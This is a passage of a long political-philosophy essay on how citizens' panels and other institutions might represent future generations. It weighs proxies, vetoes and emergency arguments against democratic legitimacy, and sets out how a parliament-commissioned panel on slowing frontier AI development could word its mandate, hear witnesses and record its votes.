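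The critics would rather give the job to one identifiable agency, whose head a minister can dismiss if its judgements are unreasonable or inconsistent. They also think that bodies with a narrow task usually do better than duties spread across every department. One of their examples, which John and MacAskill also admire, is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. It produced about 750 studies, and in a 1990 survey 91 percent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. Congress still abolished it, so an agency answers the objection about lawsuits but can be abolished, as the guardians in Israel and Hungary were.

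A deliberative body could use a simpler version that avoids litigation and excessive paperwork. The convenor would require a posterity statement only for recommendations that later people could not reverse at a reasonable cost. Before the final weekend, an independent analyst would draft two or three pages setting out the effects after 25, 100 and 1,000 years, where the forecast becomes guesswork, and who would pay to put things right. Members would then have to respond to the statement in their report before they voted.

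The only penalty would be that the document stays on the record with the analyst's name and the members' replies. This is a weak penalty, but it falls on people who are still alive and can be embarrassed. For the waste site, the statement might say that the canisters should hold for several centuries, that nobody can be sure of the groundwater after that, and that no one has worked out how to warn people who can't read any of today's languages. A panel could still choose the shallow store after reading it, but its members would have to explain why in writing.

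## Whether the body keeps its legitimacy

Suppose the nuclear waste panel recommends the deep store, and a pensioner who will pay more for electricity for the rest of her life thinks it chose wrongly. If the panel is legitimate, she has a reason to accept the result anyway. With an ordinary mini-public the reason is fairly plain, because she had the same chance of an invitation as her neighbours, the members heard both sides, and parliament can still refuse. But if ten of the members represented the people of 2150, or if a commissioner had ruled out the shallow store on their behalf, she could reasonably ask why she should accept the result.

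### Four tests and four levels of power

Most of what she could fairly complain about comes under four tests:

- **Authorisation:** living people, through a parliament, a council or a referendum, openly set up the arrangement and can end it.
- **Equal standing:** no participant counts for more because of whom she says she speaks for.
- **Challenge:** anyone can dispute a claim about what future people need, and a good objection can change the outcome.
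- **Revision:** later people can undo the result at a price they can bear.

Authorisation protects the public, and equal standing protects the body's members. Challenge matters more than usual because people living in 2150 cannot correct anyone today. Revision is the only one of the four protections they will be able to use themselves.

A representative of future people can have one of four levels of power. A witness gives evidence but takes no part in the decision. If the panel has a duty to give reasons, it must answer the representative's case in writing before it decides. A representative with a vote is counted in the total, and one with a veto can stop a proposal however the others vote.

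| | Authorisation | Equal standing | Challenge | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Passes | Passes | Passes if members can hear a rival witness | No effect |
| Duty to give reasons | Passes if the terms of reference include it | Passes | Passes | Helps a little, since later people can read the reasons |
| Vote | Needs public approval of the number of votes | Fails when the ordinary members are closely divided | Weak, since an objection cannot remove the vote | Depends on the proposal |
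| Veto | Needs a law | Fails | Fails unless others can override it | Helps against irreversible steps, but harms when delay is irreversible |

Guardians who testify, AI agents without votes and futures assemblies that only advise all act as witnesses. They begin to fail the challenge test when the panel hears only one of them, or when a witness's official title makes members reluctant to argue. Members who role-play pass the equality test if they vote as themselves after the exercise. If the convenor counted the votes they cast in role, she would be telling part of her panel how to vote.

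Requiring members to answer a posterity statement creates a duty to give reasons. This duty stays legitimate as long as nobody can reject their answer indefinitely.

Giving proxies votes is harder to defend. As the arithmetic of reserved seats showed, ten like-minded proxies can defeat a proposal that most ordinary members support. Unequal weight does not always destroy legitimacy. Wyoming and California each elect two American senators, although California has more than sixty times as many people. But Wyoming's voters can choose and replace their senators, while future generations can do neither with their proxies. A panel that only recommends could address this by publishing two totals. Its report could state that ordinary members preferred the shallow store by 49 votes to 41, and that all ten proxies voted for the deep one. The pensioner and her parliament could then see who had decided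 the matter. She would have less to complain about, because the proxies would have little more influence than a witness.

Calling the proxy a trustee does not help. Santos Campos observes that trustees and guardians seem to escape the problem of equality because they stand above the people they protect. He doubts that someone in that position represents anyone, since a representative should not claim to be above the people she represents. A trustee would also be claiming a special duty among members who are supposed to be her equals.

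A veto fails the challenge test because its holder does not have to persuade anyone. On the revision test, a veto, like the separate count of proxies' votes, guards against irreversible steps but not against dangers that grow while nobody acts. The most defensible veto would therefore cover only irreversible steps, expire after a fixed time, and allow two thirds of the ordinary members to override it, which would make it close to a power of delay.

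### The substitution argument

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that the conflict with democracy goes much deeper than the design of a veto. Their target is institutional longtermism, the view that when we evaluate institutions we should often give significant weight to their very long-term effects. Schmidt and Barrett, who defined the term, think its conflicts with democracy are less clear-cut than they first seem. Gregory and Maheshwari answer that longtermist institutions would need five features:

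1. **Permanence.** Defences against pandemics or dangerous AI take decades to build, and few people will start work that the next government may close down.
2. **Irreversibility.** An office can survive while politicians ignore its advice and cut its budget, so its decisions need protection too.
3. **Expert authority.** Most voters and legislators are not equipped to estimate extinction risks or settle questions in population ethics.
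4. **Insulation from voters.** Living people pay now and may never see the benefit, so they have good reason to vote for cuts. Officials would need long terms, perhaps 20 years, and budgets that the constitution guarantees.
5. **Priority for the future.** If quadrillions of people may live later, their interests will outweigh those of eight billion whenever the two conflict.

They then list four features that make rule democratic, replace each with what longtermism requires, and ask whether the result is still a democracy. They call this the Substitution Test.

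| Democratic feature | Replacement | Gregory and Maheshwari's example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must regularly return to the voters | Permanence | A Future Generations Council whose members serve very long terms, perhaps for life |
| A later majority can change course | Irreversibility | A constitutional rule that only a 90 percent majority can alter AI safety protocols |
| Officials answer to the people who live under their decisions | Insulation and priority for the future | Boards for "future stakeholders" that can override present majorities |
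| The future stays open to political argument | Expert authority | Fixed objectives built into a powerful AI system |

Gregory and Maheshwari compare the process to rebuilding a car. With a new engine it is still a car, but someone who also replaces the wheels, transmission, steering and frame is building something else. A country could make equivalent changes to its government and still hold elections. They answer the objection that democracies already have supreme courts and central banks by arguing that democratic choice disappears once enough institutions have that kind of protection. They allow that the exchange might be worth making, but they object that longtermists deny making it.

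### Wishes or requirements

A reader commenting on the post objected that longtermists might want the five features but don't need any of them. A safety policy that a bare majority can repeal still does some good while it lasts. Animal welfare campaigners might also like laws that 90 percent of voters could not repeal, but nobody concludes that animal welfare is incompatible with democracy. The reader added that a state could spend, say, 10 percent of its resources on the long term and decide about the rest as it does now.

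A repealable measure loses more of its value the longer the danger lasts. Suppose parliament has a 5 percent chance each year of repealing an ordinary AI safety rule, and a 0.5 percent chance of repealing an entrenched one. If the danger lasts 20 years, the ordinary rule will be in force for about 13 years on average and the entrenched rule for about 19. If it lasts 200 years, the figures are about 20 and 127. This assumes that no later parliament restores the rule, which would narrow the gap. So the reader's reply is strong for a short period of danger and weaker for a long one. Some long dangers need little from institutions, though. A good deep store, for example, keeps protecting people after parliament has closed the agency that built it.

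It would also be strange for longtermists to want permanence, given how much they fear lock-in. The reader thought it better, even from a longtermist standpoint, to leave important decisions to later people, who will probably know more. Schmidt and Barrett suggest making institutions better at improving themselves through experiment and learning. A council of experts that nobody could overrule would be bad at improving itself. If the forecasters of the 1970s had held such power, policy might still be based on their mistakes about oil and population.

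Gregory and Maheshwari's principle of reversibility also counts against some ordinary majority decisions. They write that the judgement of citizens in 2025 "has no inherent superiority" over that of citizens in 2075. A bare majority that permanently seals the waste, or installs an AI system that nobody can switch off, disregards this as much as an entrenched council does. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has a reason to let a guardian temporarily halt such a step, on much the same grounds as Thompson's trusteeship.

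These arguments are more convincing about politics than about logic. Protections that can be repealed tend to disappear once they become a burden, as Israel's guardian for future generations did, and an advocate who has lost one office will naturally ask for a stronger one. A reform that begins by giving future generations a witness could end with a council that nobody can dismiss, though voters could refuse each step.

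The argument gives a convenor conclusive reason to reject a permanent veto that no majority can override. It does not count against a witness or a duty to give reasons, because the same people still decide and can still change their minds. Reserved votes are an intermediate case. If parliament has to renew them for each new panel, officials still face the voters and later majorities can change course, but some of those who decide answer to nobody living under the decision.

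In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy's ability to correct errors and accommodate people with different values should remain useful even in a future of advanced AI and space settlement. They treat the separation of powers as a democratic institution, so on their account a court that checks the majority is part of democracy. They also warn that two recent longtermist governance proposals sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice.

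Düvel and Schmidt (2026) accept that protecting later people will often require measures that are hard to change, and that these limit the choices of the generations in between. They cite the former Soviet republics that joined the European Union, whose governments thereby made their legal and market reforms harder for successors to reverse. They compare this with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. The comparison makes the policy look more acceptable than it is, since Ulysses bound only himself, while a parliament also binds people who were never asked. Düvel and Schmidt concede this and call it a serious objection. They answer that such measures must be proportionate, meaning that the gain to future people's basic rights must outweigh the burden and no milder measure would be enough. A lasting ban on drilling beside the waste site could meet this test because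 it would burden later citizens very little, but a 90 percent rule that fixed all energy policy would fail it.

### When the stakes are very high

Some philosophers would tell the pensioner that fair procedure matters less when enough is at stake. In the best-known longtermist version, the stakes-sensitivity argument, Greaves and MacAskill argue that when far more good than usual depends on a choice, people ought to choose something close to the best option, provided that no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think these conditions hold in the most important decisions people now face. But the pensioner's question remains open, because an equal say in the laws one lives under may be such a constraint.

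Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, argues that democratic theorists already accept the principle in his title. It holds that if every procedure of one kind would produce a severely unjust result and procedures of another kind would not, we ought to use the second kind, even if it is undemocratic. The political theorist Thomas Christiano, for instance, thinks citizens' equal right to decide justifies democracy on most questions, but he would allow undemocratic institutions to protect liberal rights and an economic minimum. Very few theorists think a majority has the right to persecute a minority. Halstead then claims that democracies routinely commit severe injustices in most areas of policy, so an exception meant for rare disasters might apply almost everywhere. He does not defend the principle itself, and he is unsure whether undemocratic procedures would do better.

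Halstead's principle is difficult to apply to a panel, because it compares the actual outcomes of procedures and a convenor knows only the odds. In the AI example, the fast course has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction and the slow course 1 percent. Suppose the government will do whatever the panel recommends. If an ordinary panel is equally likely to choose either course, the chance of extinction is 10.5 percent. Adding a proxy like Ben, who would veto the fast course, might cut the chance that the panel chooses it to 30 percent and the risk of extinction to 6.7 percent. Adding a proxy like Asha, who would veto the slow course, might raise the fast course's chance to 70 percent and the risk to 14.3 percent. Any of these panels could lead to catastrophe, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one. High stakes also make a bad veto more dangerous, and the convenor cannot know which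 veto is bad without first settling the question she convened the panel to consider.

Halstead also limits his version to severe injustice, as distinct from very bad outcomes. Extinction would be a terrible injustice to the people it killed, but they are alive now and can vote. Ben and Clara disagreed about whether it would also be unjust to the people who would then never be born. A utilitarian version would count their lost lives, but it would also endorse undemocratic rule to prevent fairly small harms, and most theorists reject that conclusion. Permanent lock-in fits Halstead's version much better, because the people living under it would be its victims.

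The principle also does not favour an undemocratic procedure when a democratic one would work as well. If good evidence and a written duty to consider future generations would keep the panel from a disaster, the convenor can still choose these measures because they are fairer. High stakes could justify a veto only if she showed that the measures had failed or surely would.

### The argument from emergency

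Governments already suspend normal procedure in emergencies, and Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, tries to explain when this is legitimate. He distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe and will probably remain able to. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways its subjects can accept, which today usually means democratically and with respect for rights. In ordinary times it can achieve both. When they conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because people must survive to govern themselves. He mentions Lincoln, who suspended constitutional rights during the American Civil War, and the governments that delayed elections and restricted movement during the COVID-19 pandemic.

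Mittiga presents this as a warning to act on climate change before only authoritarian measures are left. He would allow emergency measures only if nothing else would work at the speed and scale required, they have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the crisis requires. He adds that a legislature can review and renew them, as the Roman Senate did with its dictators.

Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace objected in the Journal of Democracy that emergencies are sudden and temporary as well as dangerous. Climate change is neither sudden nor temporary, they argued, so "There is time to make laws." Mittiga (2025) replies in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* with an imaginary case in which scientists find that an asteroid will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only decades of joint effort, starting at once, can prevent the worst. Mittiga thinks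 this would plainly be an emergency.

The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can justify an extraordinary effort. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a government may act without consent, because several decades leave time for elections and even referendums. Mittiga's underlying fear is that voters will refuse. But a government that overruled them for thirty years would have changed the constitution, whatever it called its powers.

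Proxies for future people fit this argument badly in any case. Emergency powers let an executive act fast, whereas a proxy's veto slows decisions down. Waste fails the test of necessity because engineers can keep it in guarded tanks while a panel meets. An AI system that had escaped control might pass, but no government would respond by convening a hundred citizens over four weekends. Foundational legitimacy also concerns a government's own citizens. Mittiga includes the government's ability to protect those citizens later, so his view supports early preparation, but it does not entitle anyone to outvote them on behalf of people born in 2150.

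Mittiga's position is much closer to the convenor's than his critics expected. He hopes that protest will force governments to create citizens' climate assemblies with legal authority, ideally chosen by lot. He calls this far more democratic than present Western practice, though he admits that some people may see the use of such power as authoritarian. Another group of critics, in ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy*, also wants more democracy. Lazar and Wallace, in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), still maintain that eco-authoritarianism is a real position and not a straw man.

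An assembly that could make binding climate law would pass the equality test among its members, but its authorisation would be a problem because voters who disliked its laws could not vote it out. Parliament or a referendum would therefore have to grant its powers openly and be able to take them back.

### The record of democracies on the long term

For Halstead, whether undemocratic procedures would do better is an empirical question. Mittiga knows of no study that shows a clear advantage for either democratic or authoritarian states on climate policy. In the few studies that exist, corruption and economic development seem to matter more than regime type. Annual global emissions have risen by more than half since governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992. China, the United States and India now produce 42.6 percent of the total, and two of those three hold competitive elections.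 Mittiga pointed out in 2021 that several poorer authoritarian states had adopted strict climate policies while nearly all rich democracies had responded inadequately. These examples do not show what the same countries would have done under a different system.

Country rankings have the same problem. Researchers can score states on what they leave to later generations, such as forests, schools, savings and debts, and compare the averages for democracies and autocracies. But democracies are richer on average. They can afford more schools and they also consume more, so the result would partly measure wealth and would change with the weight given to emissions. A fair design would compare countries with similar incomes and levels of corruption, or follow the same country before and after a change of regime. A clear advantage for democracies would be evidence against abolishing elections, but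 a convenor could learn very little from it about ten reserved seats, because no country in such a ranking has tried them.

The evidence therefore does not show that some undemocratic arrangement would avoid the disaster, which an argument from high stakes needs as a premise. It does not show that ordinary democracy is good enough either. Düvel and Schmidt think that a bias towards the present comes from something valuable, the accountability of representatives to their voters, so they want stronger constitutional protection for future people, or an ombudsperson or citizens' assembly to represent them.

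### Whether public support authorises a stand-in

If most living people want the law to protect future generations, a stand-in for those generations might claim a mandate from that majority. Düvel and Schmidt say the belief that we owe future people moral consideration is widely shared, but they cite no polling. The evidence from what people do is mixed. By Mittiga's count, 2,364 jurisdictions in forty countries have declared a climate emergency, and the European citizens' panel asked for a council to represent future generations. Yet voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax, and a higher fuel tax in France set off the yellow vest protests.

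These signals are compatible, because people can sincerely support a principle and oppose what it would take to carry it out. A survey that asked only "Should the law protect future generations?" would measure only support for the principle. A more useful survey would randomly assign people to different versions of the question. Some would be asked about the principle alone, some about the principle with an extra £100 a year on their electricity bills, and others about an official who could delay laws on behalf of people not yet born. The fall in support from one version to the next would show how much of the mandate remained once people considered the cost or the official's power. Asking the same people again after a weekend of hearing evidence would show whether deliberation changed their minds.

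Suppose that 70 percent still agreed. They would be approving an arrangement as living citizens, which is what the authorisation test requires, but they could not appoint an agent for somebody else. If everyone in a village voted for a woman to speak for the next village, she would have their permission but not the next village's. According to Santos Campos, representation partly creates the group it represents. In an election, the voters' act binds both sides. With the distant future, those who claim to be representatives create the constituency themselves, and it can never exercise its side of the relationship, however many living people approve.

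Düvel and Schmidt also rely on hypothetical consent, which requires no appointment. They add that liberal theorists already have to imagine how living people would reason under ideal conditions, so the absence of the unborn is not a special obstacle. But hypothetical consent, like the rights of whoever is born, settles minimum standards more easily than how much more the pensioner should pay. It also does not determine who should speak for the woman of 2150 or how many votes that person should have.

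In *Intergenerational justice*, Andre Santos Campos describes a "democratic temporal puzzle" in which democracies govern for an indefinite future, but only by setting themselves short time limits. He thinks legitimacy has to come before long-term policy because without it, living people can be given no justification for looking further ahead. That is a good reason to seek their support for a particular office with stated powers. A vote in parliament or a referendum can provide this support, unlike a favourable poll, which binds nobody and cannot later be withdrawn.

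Public standards may also change. Mittiga imagines a time when people consider a government legitimate only if it gives future people formal standing. A convenor could then lose legitimacy by leaving the stand-in out. Until then, support will probably be weakest when a stand-in opposes something popular, which is when she is most useful. As a compromise, parliament could vote every ten years on whether to keep the office, with no power to close it in between because of a single unwelcome opinion. In Israel, the Knesset left the commissioner's post empty when his term ended. A fixed renewal date would have made members vote in public on whether to fill it, though it would not have saved the commissioner.

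## How panels on AI have treated future people, and how one could be run

Members of the public have already sat on several panels about AI. When nobody told them to consider future people's interests, the panels mostly left those interests out.

### Panels in Switzerland and Scotland

The fullest record is *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) by the EPFL AI Center, a research centre in Lausanne that ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 volunteered to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. These 40 met over two weekends in November 2025, questioned experts and two national legislators, and wrote 20 proposals.

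The organisers set no single question, and members chose five issues themselves: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and machine creations, and responsible use. The report contains nothing about later generations or human extinction. The closest passage is a preamble in which members urged politicians to show foresight and limit AI systems' power to make decisions on their own.

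In the questionnaire, 63 percent of respondents from the region were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59 percent were that concerned about job losses. Yet the assembly's five issues included work but not loss of control. The briefing may partly explain this, since the opening lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The organisers call the results a "working basis" for further reflection, and their report names no authority that promised to reply.

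The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes a one-day exchange in March 2026 with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. It was a meeting of stakeholders, not a mini-public, and the report does not explain how the organisers chose them. The participants at each of 13 tables worked from a different open-ended prompt and together wrote three proposed actions on cards. The University then drafted 16 recommendations to the British and Scottish governments.

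Future people are mentioned once, in the introduction, where the University writes that the questions will shape society "now and for generations to come". None of the recommendations mentions them or extinction. Participants wanted governments to plan AI infrastructure much further ahead, and cited the fifty-year commitments made to transport. Their reasons were to protect investment from short-term spending reviews and keep Britain competitive, rather than to benefit the people who will be alive in fifty years.

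According to the University, the day's most significant finding was that several tables independently called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI in which children would have a voice. The case for such an assembly is strong. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. But as in Brussels, the closest anyone came to including unborn people was to include the young.

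Both organisers also stood to gain from the recommendations. The Swiss members asked for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient, and the University of Edinburgh recommended itself as the standing assembly's partner. This does not show that anyone steered the members, and the Swiss participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also came to view AI more favourably, which might be due to good information or to the host's influence. A panel on whether to slow AI down should be hosted by an institution that does not stand to gain from its recommendations.

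### Other panels and plans for a global one

Some panels have covered AI as one of several subjects. In November 2026 about 150 randomly chosen citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, their topics included AI, and one group of proposals concerned solidarity across generations. The Commission promised only that the proposals would inform its work. In Brussels, about 65 residents were due to meet that autumn for a regional climate assembly on sustainable digital technology. AI specialists were among the advisers, and the regional government was to receive the results (Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). An "AI Risk Inquiry" run by the group Project Save the World deliberated for five weeks. The first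 item in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) is about data centres' use of water and energy.

Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* offers five templates for a worldwide panel. Citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports, meet as an independent global assembly, hold separate dialogues in many countries, contribute through an online process, or discuss AI within deliberations on other subjects. The summary lists recruitment, governance, agenda-setting, dialogue across borders, merging results and the use of AI tools as matters to settle, but does not list later generations.

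Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international negotiations, wants community decisions about AI to be informed by "everyone who they affect". Taken literally, that includes people living in 2150, but the campaign's method is the community assembly, which only people alive today can attend. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, doubts the value of global ones and prefers local and regional engagement. That makes sense for a data centre or a school's software, but extinction and lock-in are global risks that can't be dealt with locally.

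### What the calls for a slowdown ask

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

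The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that their text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger thezvi, who supports the text, reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

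The signatories want an international effort because anyone who slows alone is at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree they may have to slow down but would each lose out by doing so alone. The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give the decision to the public. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues that a citizens' assembly could slow dangerous development if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both the companies and national governments. Independence would guard against capture, but it leaves open who would authorise the assembly and who would have to respond to it. An assembly that represented humanity's present diversity would also leave out future people, on whom much of the case for slowing rests.

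A national parliament can authorise a panel and respond to it. Suppose a parliament commissions a mini-public of 100 people on the slowdown, and an organisation with no stake in AI runs it.

### Wording the mandate

The mandate should ask for something a panel can do well. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share. They are also too slow to choose the response to an emergency, but they can set limits in advance on what officials may do. The panel can therefore decide how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the government should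 act, and how far the government may then go, but it should not have to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

The convenor has to choose between a yes-or-no question and one with conditions. "Should AI development be slowed?" gives a clear answer that a government can't easily reinterpret. But "slowed" is ambiguous. The restrictions that Fortune (2026) describes from that summer suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and delayed the full rollout of one of OpenAI's, so they held up finished products, while the July letter is about the work of building new ones. A panel could vote yes with half its members thinking of each. A question with three possible answers is safer:

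*Should the government support an international agreement to slow the development of the most capable AI systems now, support building the means to do so and use them only under stated conditions, or support neither? Consider people alive today and people born later separately.*

Early agreement is a sign that the question is worded too vaguely. Anthis and colleagues simulated 1,000 discussions in which AI agents debated rules for swarms of such agents, and found that the agents agreed on a text as early as the procedure allowed. Disagreement persisted only in a different task, where the agents had to divide a fixed budget. People are not AI agents, but a panel asked whether AI should advance "at a responsible pace" would probably agree just as quickly, and the agreement would mean just as little. Before the first meeting, the convenor should show the question to a signatory of the letter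 and to an opponent of any slowdown, and rewrite it if either thinks it unfair.

### Choosing time spans

"People born later" needs an end date, or an explicit decision not to have one. As with posterity statements, a short span keeps panel members to a future they can picture, while a long one includes most of the people longtermists count but extends beyond what anyone can forecast.

Choosing a time span is a little easier for AI than for nuclear waste. A waste canister may start to leak in a century nobody can foresee, whereas the AI disasters at issue would begin within a few decades, if they happen at all, and then last. The panel can therefore use one span for when a disaster might begin, say the next 20 years, and another for the people whose interests it counts. It can base the first span on evidence, but the second is a moral choice that can determine the panel's conclusion.

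In an example with invented figures, a two-year slowdown would delay new medicines, causing 10 million deaths among people now alive, but would also reduce the risk of extinction. The table shows the expected number of lives this reduction saves. It counts a person who is never born as a life lost, which Clara would reject.

| Whom the panel counts | Risk falls by 1 in 100 | Risk falls by 1 in 1,000 | Risk falls by 1 in 10,000 |
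|---|---|---|---|
| The living (8 billion) | 80 million | 8 million | 0.8 million |
| Also people born in the next 50 years (14.5 billion in all) | 145 million | 14.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Also people born in the next 3,000 years (308 billion in all) | 3.1 billion | 308 million | 31 million |

If the slowdown reduces the risk by 1 in 100, it is worth losing 10 million lives whether or not the panel counts future people, so the panel doesn't need to settle questions of population ethics. The gap between the fast and slow courses was far larger, at 19 percentage points. A reduction of 1 in 1,000 isn't enough if the panel counts only people alive today, but it is enough once the panel includes births over the next 50 years. At 1 in 10,000, the panel would have to include births some way into the following millennia. With 10¹⁴ future people, a reduction of 1 in 10 million would be enough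 to balance the loss.

A recommendation that flips in this way may still be right, but it depends on the population assumption. The panel should then report a conditional result, such as "we favour slowing if people born after 2075 count fully". The procedure has failed if the report gives one answer and leaves out the condition, or if the organisers chose the span after seeing which answer it gave. The terms of reference should fix at least two spans before anyone hears evidence.

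### Hearing two witnesses who disagree

The convenor could ask one neutral expert to summarise what a slowdown might mean for future people. This costs little and avoids role-play, but members could not see what the expert had left out. Two witnesses, each speaking for future people but reaching opposite conclusions, would reveal such omissions.

The first might argue that people in 2150 would want their ancestors to have taken the time to learn how to control such systems. The second could point to the harms of delay, but also to the power of an authority able to halt AI development everywhere, which later citizens might find hard to abolish. Such an authority could also lock in the current balance of power among companies and countries. So a witness could sincerely oppose a slowdown for fear of lock-in, just as another could sincerely support one for fear of extinction.

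If the two witnesses also disagree about the size of the risk, members won't know whether the dispute is about facts or values. Before the witnesses testify, an independent researcher should give both the same low, middle and high estimates of the risk, and each should state her recommendation for all three. In the simulations by Anthis and colleagues, agents had more influence on the final policy if they spoke later or put their preferences into numbers. Whether this carries over to human witnesses is unknown, but tossing a coin to decide who speaks first and giving that witness a short second turn would take little time.

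Each witness should also have to name something that later people would probably want and that counts against her own recommendation. The witness for slowing AI might concede that later people would want the medicines sooner. A witness who can think of nothing is presenting her own opinion as theirs. Panel members should know who pays each witness. Employees of AI companies know the technology best, but their employers could lose from a slowdown, or gain from one that held back their rivals.

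### A role-play round

A convenor short of time might prefer to spend this session on more evidence. The Japanese results give her some reason to, since a good briefing seems to have moved adults about as much as playing a role did. Role-play has another weakness on this subject. Anyone who plays a person living in 2150 is playing someone who, like Asha, exists only if the future turns out well enough to contain them. Players could tell the panel they were glad it had pressed ahead, but none of them could speak for a world in which nobody was left.

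For that reason the round should cover lock-in and the quality of later lives, while members debate extinction as themselves. Half the panel, chosen by lot, could speak as people of 2150 living under AI rules written in the 2020s and tell the other half which rules they would like to change. Everyone should then vote as themselves.

To find out whether playing people of 2150 adds anything, the organisers need to know what each member thought beforehand, so members should privately record their view of a slowdown on the first morning. Suppose 20 of 40 members favoured a slowdown and 20 opposed it. If 18 of those in favour and only 3 of those opposed then say that people in 2150 wanted the slowdown, members have apparently attributed their own opinions to the people they play. If the figures were 12 and 10, members' earlier views would explain very little.

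A match does not prove bad faith, because someone who thinks the danger is great will naturally favour a slowdown and expect later people to be grateful for it. The facilitator can check whether players are reasoning about later people by running the scene twice, first telling them that the danger in the 2020s had been one in 10,000, and then that it had been one in ten. Players who are should say different things in the two scenes. If they give the same speech, the panel should treat it as their own view.

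### Recording the vote

The four tests count against giving proxies votes, so the simplest course is not to give them any. If parliament insists on proxy votes, the clerk should count the votes of the 100 ordinary members first and publish that result separately. The ballot should be secret, since few people will want to vote openly against "future generations".

Suppose the members vote as follows, and ten proxies all want to slow AI now.

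| | Ordinary members | With ten proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Slow now | 48 | 58 |
| Build the means, use them under conditions | 37 | 37 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 |
| Needed for a majority | 51 | 56 |

There is a majority for slowing AI now only if the proxies' votes are counted. If a headline announced that the panel "backs a slowdown", the vote would have gone wrong. But 85 of the 100 members want at least the means to slow AI, which is what the July letter asked for, and they are a majority with or without the proxies. The panel should lead with that majority and report the rest as a division of opinion.

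Members should vote on arrival, after the witnesses, after the role-play, and at the end, rather than only once. If support for slowing AI development jumps straight after the role-play and falls back by the final afternoon, the effect was brief. If it jumps on the last afternoon, members have no time to reconsider, so the convenor should offer them another vote a week or two later.

### Publishing reasons

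Either the organisers or the members can write up the panel's reasons. A professional summary is easier to read and reaches ministers sooner. The Edinburgh report has these advantages, but the University warns that its recommendations are not a verbatim record, so readers can't tell what came from the participants and what came from the host. At the Swiss assembly, facilitators edited the proposals on a large screen while members watched, and the organisers did not change the approved wording. Some of that wording is clumsy, but it is the members' own. The slowdown panel should use the Swiss method for both its recommendations and its reasons, including the minority's reasons.

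A panel should give its reasons in two lists, one for benefits and harms to people now alive and one for those to people born later. Members who wanted a slowdown because of cyberattacks or their jobs could then say so without claiming to speak for future generations. Members should also say which later people they have in mind and what they assume about the risk. If "generations to come" appears in the introduction but not among the reasons, the mention is only rhetorical. The same is true of a second list that only repeats the first in the future tense.

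The parliament should commit in advance to accepting or rejecting each recommendation by a fixed date and giving a reason. Neither the Swiss nor the Edinburgh participants had such a commitment.

### Setting a date for review

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to greet another tree. He wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A panel that meets for four weekends and then disperses is slow by that standard. A review after 30 years, like those in John's scheme, would come far too late to correct a mistake made about AI in 2026.

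A fixed review date, such as twelve months after the report, is hard for a government to evade, but the facts may change long before then. A review triggered by an event, such as a serious loss of control or another major power's decision to join or leave an agreement, would respond to such changes, but ministers can deny that the event has occurred. The panel should set both a date and triggers, and an independent auditor should decide whether a trigger has occurred. Half of the reviewers could come from the original panel, because they know the evidence, and the rest from a new lottery, because they have no earlier vote to defend. Following Xiyue, the reviewers would also check whether officials had kept within the first panel's limits for emergencies, such as a rule that no minister may halt development for more than 60 days without parliament's consent.

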